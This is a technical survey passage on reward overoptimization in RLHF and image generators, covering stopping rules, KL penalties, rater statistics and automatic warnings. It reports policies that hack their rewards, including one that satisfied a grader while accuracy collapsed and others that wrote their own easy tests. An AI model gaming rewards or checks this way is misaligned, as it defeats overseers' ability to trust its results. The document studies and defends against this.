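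The conclusion reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, if quality has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches higher and higher quality as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues tested which case applied to two open reward models, one based on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous.

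They also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is evidence against an easy exploit of this kind, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

These results do not explain Gao's peak, because light-tailed, independent errors should not produce one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the critic is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the average. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds an error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. A calculation from these assumptions gives an average quality of 0.74 among outputs that score above 1, but only 0.34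 among those that score above 3. About 97% of the second group are mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

When the error is independent of quality, selecting for high scores also can't bring average quality below its starting level, because a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given threshold. Gold scores did fall below that level in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, so independent error, even with heavy tails, is not enough to explain the drop.

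### The geometry of a peak

In the examples so far, quality falls because the critic is wrong about particular outputs. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that quality can also fall because of limits on what a policy can do, and derived a stopping rule from this. They studied small environments with a finite number of states and actions, each with a true reward R₀ and an imperfect proxy R₁, which corresponds to the critic's score.

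Their first step is to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at time t)

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The policy's total expected reward is the sum of η(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions. We can therefore treat each policy as a point in space and each reward function as a direction, and a policy's reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

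The possible points fill a convex solid with flat faces. The faces exist because the frequency of an action can't fall below zero. The disagreement between R₀ and R₁ is the angle θ between their directions, measured within the space that the solid occupies. If θ is zero, they rank all policies identically.

Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It starts inside the solid and moves straight along R₁, which also raises R₀ as long as θ is below 90°. When it reaches a wall, it turns and slides along the wall. Its direction now makes an angle φ with R₁, and φ can only stay the same or grow as training reaches more walls. The true reward falls whenever training moves in a direction more than 90° from R₀.

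The angle between the proxy and the true reward stays the same throughout training. The true reward starts to fall because the easy steps, which improve both, have run out, and the remaining ways to raise the proxy lower the true reward. A larger angle or longer training makes this more likely.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in mazes, random environments and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In many examples, the fall came later when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

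### A rule for stopping in time

Nobody in practice knows the direction of R₀, but someone may be willing to assume that it lies within some angle θ of R₁. A step at an angle φ from R₁ is then at most φ + θ from R₀, so it can't lower the true reward while φ + θ is no more than 90°. Training can measure φ from the proxy alone, because the proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

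( J₁(next) − J₁(current) ) / ‖η(next) − η(current)‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

J₁ is the policy's total proxy reward, and ‖R₁‖, the length of R₁ within the space of the solid, is the maximum rate at which J₁ can increase. Training must stop when the rate of increase falls to 17% of that maximum for θ = 10°, 50% for θ = 30°, and 87% for θ = 60°. When θ is large, training can therefore cover little more than the first, straight part of the path.

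Karwowski and colleagues proved that a step satisfies the inequality if and only if it would lower the reward under at least one reward function within the angle θ. Because the rate of gain only declines along the path, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case reward across all reward functions of a given size within that angle.

The guarantee depends on θ. If the assumed angle is larger than the real one, training stops sooner than it has to, but the true reward still doesn't fall. If the assumed angle is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The rule needs no ratings of the policy's behavior during training, so human judgment enters only beforehand, when someone decides how far to trust the proxy.

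### Does the rule stop too early?

The rule protects against every reward function within the angle, but most of them would have kept rising after the stop, so one could object that it stops too early to be useful. For example, suppose the proxy in a platform game gives points for moving right, and there is a pit near the start. Learning to move right would at first also make the player more likely to fall into the pit, so a reward for falling into pits would agree with the proxy until the player learned to jump. A rule that guarded against that reward would end training at the first obstacle.

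The bound on the angle is meant to answer this objection by excluding rewards so opposed to the proxy, and a small enough θ does exclude them. But the objection stands if the person choosing θ has little idea how good the proxy is.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but stopping early meant forgoing an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, so the 10% average came from a minority of runs with large losses. In a maze with a cliff, the median loss was above 40%, and a quarter of runs lost more than 70%. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

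Stopping early helped more where the fall would have been larger. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the runs that did have a fall, and on that line, stopping early breaks even when the fall is about a fifth of the full range of true reward. For smaller falls, the line predicts that the rule gives up more true reward than it saves. The line explains less than a quarter of the variation, so this is only a rough guide. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential, and they hope for looser versions that perform better.

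Finding the angle θ is a harder problem than the reward lost by stopping early. They suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward. But θ depends on all states and actions, including those an ordinary policy almost never reaches. A reward model could agree with raters on nearly every normal summary and still disagree sharply with them on strange text. An estimate of θ based on comparisons of normal summaries would then be too small, and training would continue into the region where extremal errors occur.

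The rule also requires η, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in large environments. Even in the small ones, Karwowski and colleagues found it infeasible to calculate the steepest path exactly and used approximations. For a language model, every partial text is a different state, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as a procedure.

They propose a version that relies less on the first guess. Training runs until the rule would stop it, and then someone consults an expensive but reliable source to get a better proxy and a smaller angle. Early training needs very little of this extra information. If the angle eventually shrinks to zero, the process provably ends at the best policy for the true reward. If the source is a group of raters, though, their consistent mistakes remain.

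### Stopping compared with a KL penalty

Most developers who want to limit overoptimization have used a simpler tool, a penalty on KL distance. In theory, if a penalized run continues until it settles, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(C/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here C is the critic's score for the output and β is the strength of the penalty. Choosing β therefore determines where training settles, while early stopping picks a point before that.

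Gao and colleagues compared runs with different penalties, in which the policy and the critic each had 1.2 billion parameters. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping early would have. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise argues that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance, which already acts as an implicit penalty.

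At the same KL distance, a penalized policy had a higher critic score than an unpenalized one but no higher gold score. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues turned it off in their other experiments. The gap may widen because a penalized policy takes more training steps to cover the same distance, which gives it more chances to find the critic's errors. For someone watching a run, a critic score reached under a strong penalty therefore deserves more suspicion, even though the policy has stayed close to its starting point.

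Later experiments showed that a penalty could remove overoptimization but could also reduce the policy's performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a single small reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold score. With five reward models trained from different random seeds, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the score. This worked when the policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a deduction for disagreement. *ODIN* (2024) found a similar trade-off in policies that learn to write ever longer answers. A heavier penalty curbed the length, but it also kept the policy near its starting point and lowered its win score.

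Both results fit the argument in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that a KL penalty is a "last-resort hedge." The penalty limits the damage a faulty critic can do but does not improve the critic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead retrained the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. A policy could then train against it without a KL penalty, whereas removing the penalty with the original reward model led to overoptimization.

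Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with early stopping in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies of three sizes to follow instructions and used early stopping in every run. Some runs had no other protection, some added a KL penalty, and others combined the penalty with reference resets, which regularly replace the starting policy with the current one as the point from which the penalty measures distance. The last group used gradient regularization without a KL penalty. This method penalizes the squared length of the gradient, the vector of slopes that training follows, and so favors policies whose score changes little when their parameters change slightly. The reasoning is that a sharp peak in the critic's score is more likely to be an error than a broad one.

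A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, supplied the preferences for training and judged the resulting answers against reference answers. The win rates were:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With KL penalty and reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
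| With gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

A KL penalty improved on early stopping alone at every size, whereas Gao and colleagues had found the two interchangeable.

A separate experiment with a gold model for Reddit summaries suggests that quality depends on the route training takes as well as the distance. In theory, a run with several resets should end at the same policy as a single run with a proportionally weaker penalty. But for a 1-billion-parameter policy, no penalty weight that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the gold scores obtained with resets. The win rate was 78% with resets and 62% with an ordinary penalty. Resets brought no improvement for one of the four policies.

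They also ran a test on grade-school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. A small language model with access to the correct answers graded the policies' solutions. Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to satisfy the grader while its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it ended at 55.5%, and with gradient regularization at 67.8%. When a program did the grading instead, the KL penalty did not help this policy and lowered the accuracy of a smaller one from 52% to 44%. A penalty is worth using only if the critic is unreliable, which helps explain why many developers have dropped it when they train on answers that a program can check.

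Gradient regularization can also fail. If the critic makes the same error over a broad range of outputs, the faulty region is flat, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could then steer training towards it. All the methods they tested still needed an outside signal. For each one, they searched for the best strength at each model size and decided when to stop by the policy's win rate rather than the reward model's score.

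## Detecting the peak with raters and automatic warnings

The most direct outside signal is the policy's win rate at each checkpoint, and training should end at about the point where the win rate stops rising. The reliability of this measurement depends on the opponent, the raters' instructions and the number of comparisons.

### Setting up the comparison

Absolute scores are a poor way to track quality during a training run. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as labelers adjusted to the changing policy's outputs. Such drift could hide a fall in quality or be mistaken for one. The team switched to comparisons and, in its final evaluations, shuffled the outputs so that labelers couldn't tell from the order which model had written each one.

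The opponent should be close to the policy in quality, because improvements are harder to detect when the policy already wins nearly every comparison. Ziegler's summarizer beat the human-written summaries of Reddit posts in 96% of comparisons. If labelers' choices follow the logistic formula that reward models use, an improvement that would raise a win rate from 60% to 65% against a closer opponent would raise 96% only to 96.7%, and detecting it would take about seven times as many comparisons. A second opponent can also expose a flaw. The same summarizer won only 45% of comparisons with a rule that copied the first three sentences, which suggests that the labelers liked copying.

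The instructions given to labelers determine what the win rate measures. Stiennon and colleagues asked for the summary that best kept the essence of the post, then listed clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, with more weight on the earlier items. They gave no firm rule for weighing one against another and expected labelers to learn this from practice and feedback. A policy could therefore raise its win rate by covering more of the post while becoming somewhat less accurate.

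Length is a further complication because policies often write longer outputs as training goes on. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, their policies' win rates against the human-written summaries fell by about 5 points. The difference between two checkpoints may be no larger than that.

### How far raters agree

Even trained raters often disagree. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries by a single imitation-trained model, where guessing would give 50%. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Given these margins of error, the two rates hardly differ.

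The labelers were also selected partly for agreeing with the researchers. In a paid training round, they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Stiennon and colleagues kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. High agreement shows that the labelers had learned the researchers' standard, which could itself be wrong.

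Agreement also depends on the pair of summaries being compared. It ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers comparing two summaries from the same trained policy, to about 85%, for the most proficient labelers comparing an imitation-trained model's summary with a human-written one. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, perhaps because one pointed out something the other had missed, or because one gave way.

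A simple model shows what disagreement costs. Suppose one output in each pair is better, and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two raters then agree with probability

a = (1 − e)² + e², which gives (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1

If raters err independently, each with probability e, their errors multiply the measured gap between two win rates by 1 − 2e. Two raters then agree with probability a, where 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)². The number of comparisons needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so it is proportional to 1/(2a − 1). If agreement falls from 85% to 65%, a team needs 2.3 times as many comparisons.

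It is usually better to spend money on labeling more pairs than on collecting more labels per pair, and Stiennon and colleagues collected a single label for most of their pairs. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. In the simple model, with 72% agreement between raters, a majority of three is worth only about 1.6 single labels. The model assumes that raters err independently. If they share a mistake, they agree more often, so the formula overestimates their accuracy.

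### How many comparisons a reading takes

Suppose the win rate is 60% at one checkpoint and 65% at another. The number of comparisons that each checkpoint needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally good checkpoints will appear to differ in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is about 1,470 comparisons per checkpoint. Smaller differences are far more expensive:

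| Win rates to tell apart | Comparisons per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% and 62% | about 9,300 |
| 60% and 61% | about 37,500 |

The last row matters because quality changes slowly near a peak. Under the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, missing the best distance by 25% loses about 6% of the peak gain. If the win rate has the same shape and rises from 50% to 65%, that loss is about 1 percentage point. Raters can't locate the peak this precisely at any reasonable cost, but such a small miss loses almost nothing, and raters can still identify a checkpoint that is clearly past the peak.

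The 64,832 comparisons behind the Reddit summarizer are enough for 44 readings of 1,470 comparisons each. Collecting them took thousands of labeler hours, so one reading at the same pace would take at least 45 hours, or about a day's work for a team of six. People can therefore judge a handful of checkpoints in a run, or a few dozen if the budget is large, but not every update.

Comparing two checkpoints directly takes fewer comparisons than measuring each against the same opponent. Under the logistic formula, a policy that wins 65% of the time against some opponent will beat one that wins 60% against the same opponent in about 55% of direct comparisons. Distinguishing that rate from an even split takes about 690 comparisons in total, compared with 2,940 for measuring the two policies separately. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because checkpoints from the same run write similar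 outputs and people agree least about similar outputs.

Rating more texts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. To compare two summarizers, Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 texts and a majority of three labelers, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Their Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 labels 79% of the time, but it beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Sampling error is too small to explain the loss to the 30,000-label model. Ziegler and colleagues pointed to the considerable variation between training runs, which they could not afford to measure with human raters. Comparing checkpoints within a single run avoids this variation, but the next run may peak at a quite different step.

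### Waiting for several declines

A single lower reading may be noise, so a team can wait until k readings in a row are each lower than the one before, then stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. The obvious choice is the checkpoint with the highest reading, though that reading is probably high partly by luck.

Suppose the true win rate is still rising by 2 points per checkpoint, and each reading uses 1,470 comparisons. Noise will still make the next reading lower than the last about 13% of the time. Two declines in a row will happen only about 0.2% of the time, well below the 1.7% expected if the declines were independent, because a reading that is low by chance is usually followed by a higher one. Waiting for the second decline takes extra computation but doesn't reduce quality, as long as someone has saved the earlier checkpoints.

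The rule is much less reliable when quality has leveled off. All orderings of k + 1 readings are then equally likely, and only one declines at every step, so the chance of k straight declines is 1 in 6 for k = 2 and 1 in 24 for k = 3. Over ten readings, two declines in a row occur at least once 77% of the time, and three in a row 23% of the time. Stopping on a true plateau does no harm, but two declines in a row don't prove overoptimization.

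In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on automatic evaluation scores, such as benchmark results, for a cloud service that trains many customers' models. They simulated all the workloads. The main test had 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, and in the rest it kept rising. The service stopped a run after two consecutive declines in the score.

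Of the runs the automatic warning stopped, 98% were past a peak (the precision), and it caught 99% of the runs that had one (the recall). It also stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. Zhang and colleagues also tried stopping every RLHF run at 65% of its planned length, which caught every run with a peak but cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. Another rule stopped runs when the training loss leveled off. It caught only 38% of the runs with a peak, since the loss levels off at a similar point in healthy runs.

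The best k depends on how often the model is evaluated. About 96 of the simulated runs had a peak, and the service stopped 127 runs with k = 1, 93 with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and 2 with k = 4. It received a new score after every 15% of a run, so even the earliest peaks were followed by only about three scores, too few to show four declines. With k = 2, evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

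Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise in the scores. At a standard deviation of 0.05, precision was 91% and recall was 89%. At 0.12, they were 81% and 70%. If the score were a human win rate, a standard deviation of 0.05 would correspond to about 100 comparisons per checkpoint. A sample that small could be enough because the simulated falls in score were large, between 0.1 and 0.3.

The high precision and recall therefore apply to curves designed to have a clear peak, with independent noise at each reading. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs. The experiment used no human ratings, and the simulation treats the evaluation score as the true measure of quality, so it can't show what would happen if the benchmark had the same flaw as the critic.

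### When nobody is looking

A human stopping rule works only if someone reads the outputs during training. While training a policy to continue stories in a positive tone, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards the continuations people would rate lowest. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the story's opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

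Anyone who had read a few outputs would have stopped the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every labeler the power to do so, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the production line. If half the outputs are bad, a sample of ten will include at least one bad output 99.9% of the time. For a fault that affects 1% of outputs, it takes a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Frequent small samples can catch disasters between the large comparisons used to find the peak.

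Someone also has to check the raters' work. To identify careless workers, Ziegler's labeling contractor mixed questions with known answers into the real ones. The known questions used outputs from the starting policy, so they became easier to recognize as the trained policy changed. This made the check weakest late in training, when accurate ratings matter most for finding the peak. Ziegler and colleagues often didn't learn that label quality had slipped until after a run was over, sometimes well after.

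### Scores from other models

Automatic signals can cover every checkpoint. But Stiennon and colleagues checked some of them against human ratings and found that they became less reliable as the policy improved. The word-overlap metric ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from imitation-trained models. On pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The probability that an imitation-trained model assigned to each summary did no better on these pairs, while the reward models agreed with labelers 62% of the time.

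A second reward model, which the policy does not train against, is therefore a more promising warning signal. If the critic's score keeps rising while the second model's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error that the second model does not share. The gold reward model of Gao and colleagues detects every fall in quality because its scores define quality in their experiments. In a real project, both models learn from human choices. If they learn from the same comparisons, both will tend to reproduce the mistakes in them, and the second model's score will not fall when the policy exploits a mistake they share.

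Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, used the current critic to decide when to stop. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy in rounds and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They compared each checkpoint with the previous round's policy on 2,000 fixed prompts, counting a win whenever the critic scored the checkpoint's answer higher. They kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate and ended training if that rate was below 60%.

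To test the threshold, they ran four rounds and checked the results with AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed model and corrects for length:

| Round | Win rate over the previous policy, judged by the critic | AlpacaEval-2 win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

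The rule ended training in the fourth round and kept the policy from the third, which GPT-4 also judged to be the best. But the critic still preferred the fourth policy to the third, though by a smaller margin than before, so a threshold of 50% would not have stopped training.

Shi and colleagues chose the 60% threshold with the first round's 63.5% in mind and did not check it against human ratings. A single experiment can't show that the same threshold would suit another critic. A policy that exploited a serious flaw in the critic would win by a wide margin and pass the test. Stopping in time was especially important because their method retrains the critic on pairs in which the newer policy's answer usually counts as the better one. After a bad round, the critic would learn to prefer worse answers.

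A language model can also replace the raters and judge each checkpoint directly. This makes thousands of comparisons practical, so random noise is no longer much of a problem, but a larger sample doesn't remove the judge's own preferences. If it favors longer answers, it will favor them at every checkpoint, and the win rate it reports may keep rising after people would have seen a decline.

### Outliers inside a reward model

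Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for signs of overoptimization in a reward model's internal representation of each answer. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses an answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from that list alone. Its training aims to maximize

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

X is the text, S is its compressed version, Y is the human preference, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favors compressed versions that predict which answer people prefer. The second penalizes any other information about the text, and β sets the balance between the two.

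The alarm compares new answers with those of the starting policy. Miao and colleagues compress a set of the starting policy's answers and calculate their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a new answer with compressed version s, they calculate

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far s lies from the average relative to the usual spread in that direction. If the starting policy's answers are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so we can calculate how rare a given distance is. When s has 128 numbers, a typical answer has a distance of about 11.3, and 1% of the starting policy's answers lie beyond 13.

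The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the current policy's answers that lie beyond this 1% cutoff. In principle, it starts at about 1% and rises as the policy produces more answers unlike its initial ones.

Miao and colleagues tested MOP with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the critic was an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 flagged answers that were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic as reward hacking, which means exploiting the critic without serving the user. Most of the flagged answers were outliers. One policy, asked about soil for cacti, gave sensible advice, wished the reader good luck, and then started a new list of steps for moving a succulent outdoors.

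They also used MOP to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model. On two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy had a higher win rate against the starting policy than the policy from a full run or one trained with a KL penalty. InfoRM was not the critic in these runs, so a team can use it solely to monitor training. The extra model seems necessary, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably match the flagged answers.

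MOP measures how unusual an answer is, and an answer can be wrong without being unusual. A fluent, relevant answer of normal length that contains a false statement would meet none of GPT-4's three criteria and might lie close to the average. GPT-4 supplied both the flags and the win rates in these tests, and Miao and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the claim that its judgments match people's.

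### Predicting the turn before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to forecast before a training run started when reward hacking would take over. They trained policies to solve programming problems, with rewards from a program rather than a learned critic, and deliberately left loopholes in the task. In one version, they told the policy in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but they did not provide the function, so the policy could earn full reward by writing its own easy tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks.

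Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else for each problem, without modeling the network itself. At every step it draws a batch of imaginary outputs from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities based on which outputs earned reward. Success with a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. They estimated the strength of these effects from ten real runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans, which differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of outputs per problem.

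The simulator's predictions of the median onset had an average error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real onsets. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies a good deal from run to run and the simulator can repeat a run 100 times with very little compute. The 11.3% slightly understates the error because it includes one plan on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. Presumably that plan's runs never reached the halfway mark, in which case the scoring counts the last step as the onset. The average error for the other seven plans is 12.9%.

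The rate of hacking before training did not predict the onset of hacking well. Drawing more outputs per problem made the onset earlier, probably because it gave the policy more chances to find a hack. Starting with easy problems also led to an early onset. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to help choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orders.

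The method depends on a detector that can recognize each hack. In these experiments a program could do that by running the code, but there is no such detector for a summary that is slightly more persuasive than it should be. Deng and colleagues used no human ratings, and they tested only two small models and only loopholes they already knew about.

If someone adapted the method to learned critics, its forecast could help a team decide when to schedule its few large human readings. The readings would have to begin well before the predicted step, because half of the outputs would already be hacks by that step.

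## Image generators, where people stop by looking

Images suit a human stopping rule better than text does. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), a test of how real generated images look, cites findings that people need about 150 milliseconds of attention to interpret an image and 120 to respond to a face. A reviewer can therefore look over dozens of samples in the time it takes to check one summary against its post. If the only goal is for a picture to look like a photograph, the human rating is also close to ground truth. Developers of generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that train against a discriminator, also looked at samples because the training losses were of little help.

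### Why neither loss says when to stop

In the basic version of the method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, the discriminator trains to raise

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

where D(x) is the discriminator's score for image x, and the generator trains to lower V. If the discriminator were always the best possible one, V would equal

V = 2·JSD(p_data, p_gen) − log 4

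The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and log 2 if they don't overlap. V would then fall from 0 towards −1.39 as the generator improved, and someone could stop training when it leveled off.

In practice the discriminator is never optimal, so V depends mostly on which model is ahead. An untrained discriminator that scores every image 1/2 gives V = −1.39, the same value as for a perfect generator. If both models improve at the same pace, V can stay level while the images develop from noise into faces. If the discriminator gets far ahead, V moves towards 0 however good the images look, perhaps because the discriminator has picked up a pixel pattern that no viewer would notice.

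*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 20 generators and 20 discriminators saved from a single training run on photographs of house numbers. Every discriminator judged every generator, and a generator's win rate was the share of images, real and generated, that the discriminator got wrong. Averaged over all the discriminators, the win rate tracked an established measure of quality. When the average left out pairings of generators and discriminators from widely separated points in training, it no longer showed the generator's progress. The training loss has the same limitation, because it comes entirely from pairings of a generator and a discriminator at the same point in training.

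Glicko2, a rating system for players of competitive games, recovered the signal. It gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The ratings tracked the generator's progress even without matches between checkpoints far apart in training. This tournament uses only saved checkpoints and needs no human raters.

### Looking, with and without a clock

The simplest substitute for the loss is to generate a sheet of samples at each checkpoint and look at it. Starting from the same random noise each time makes the images easier to compare. *MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for fine-tuning image generators, shows one run this way. In one row of images, a grasshopper appears by update 50 and a moustache by update 75.

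Whether a generated image passes as real depends on who is looking. Olsson and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which Alec Radford, a deep learning researcher, could spot GAN images almost perfectly, although the same images fooled many crowdworkers.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make such judgments repeatable. In their timed test, an evaluator briefly sees an image, followed by noise patterns that prevent an afterimage, and decides whether the image was real. Exposures start at 500 milliseconds, then shorten after correct answers and lengthen after mistakes, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The score is the exposure time at which the evaluator settles, which in theory is the one that allows 75% accuracy. The untimed test shows 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the percentage of mistakes, so 50% means that people are guessing. Evaluators first had to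 classify at least 65% of a practice set correctly.

Thirty evaluators per model gave reasonably stable results, at a cost of about $360 for the timed test and $60 for the untimed one. For four GANs that generated small pictures of faces, 64 pixels wide, the results were:

| Generator | Exposure needed | Mistakes without a time limit | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 50.7% | 131.7 |
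| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% | 43.6 |

In small images, people judged 62% of StyleGAN's faces to be real, compared with 61% of real faces. When the faces were 1,024 pixels wide, StyleGAN's best score was only 27.6%, so the small size had hidden many flaws.

The untimed test can also track a training run. StyleGAN scored 29.5% after 4,000 epochs, 45.9% after 9,000 and 50.3% after 25,000. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a review, considers HYPE more reliable than automatic measures but says it can't be used to monitor training. The test is too slow to run at every update, but testing 20 checkpoints would cost about $1,200, which many projects could afford. A more serious limit is that the test can register little further improvement once people are guessing. The three scores also only rose, so they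 don't show whether the test would detect a decline.

### Automatic distances

The last column of the table is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for years the usual automatic measure. It passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the network's internal features. Each set of images then has an average feature vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and

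FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½ )

where r stands for real and g for generated. With a single feature of standard deviation σ, this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². A generator whose images are individually fine but too much alike has too small a σ, and its FID gets worse.

Across six face generators, Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between FID and human judgment (−0.03, where −1 would be perfect agreement because lower FID is better). StyleGAN had the worst FID, 131.7, although people found its faces the most realistic. Six models is a small sample. StyleGAN's FID is also odd, because the same model scored well on KID, a related measure.

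Some of the disagreement between FID and human judgment arises because the evaluators judged faces one at a time, whereas FID also gets worse when the images lack variety. Zhou and colleagues tested the large-face StyleGAN with and without truncation, which draws the starting noise from nearer the middle of its range and so produces more typical, less varied faces. Truncation raised people's error rate from 19.0% to 27.6% but worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8.

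The usefulness of a Fréchet distance depends on the features used to compute it. Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on 70,000 hand-drawn apples and measured the distance with features from a classifier of house numbers. The distance stopped improving at iteration 1,300, though the drawings kept visibly improving. Another automatic score rated the untrained generator highest. The tournament ratings kept rising as the drawings improved, but each match depends on single images, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a generator with little variety can do well.

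### Fine-tuning against a frozen critic

Much of image generation has since moved to diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. Their basic training needs no discriminator. Developers bring in a learned critic afterwards, when they fine-tune the model to score well with a frozen reward model, such as PickScore or HPS, trained on people's choices between images. Others use a predictor of aesthetic ratings. The score can keep rising after quality has started to fall, as it did with the Reddit summarizer.

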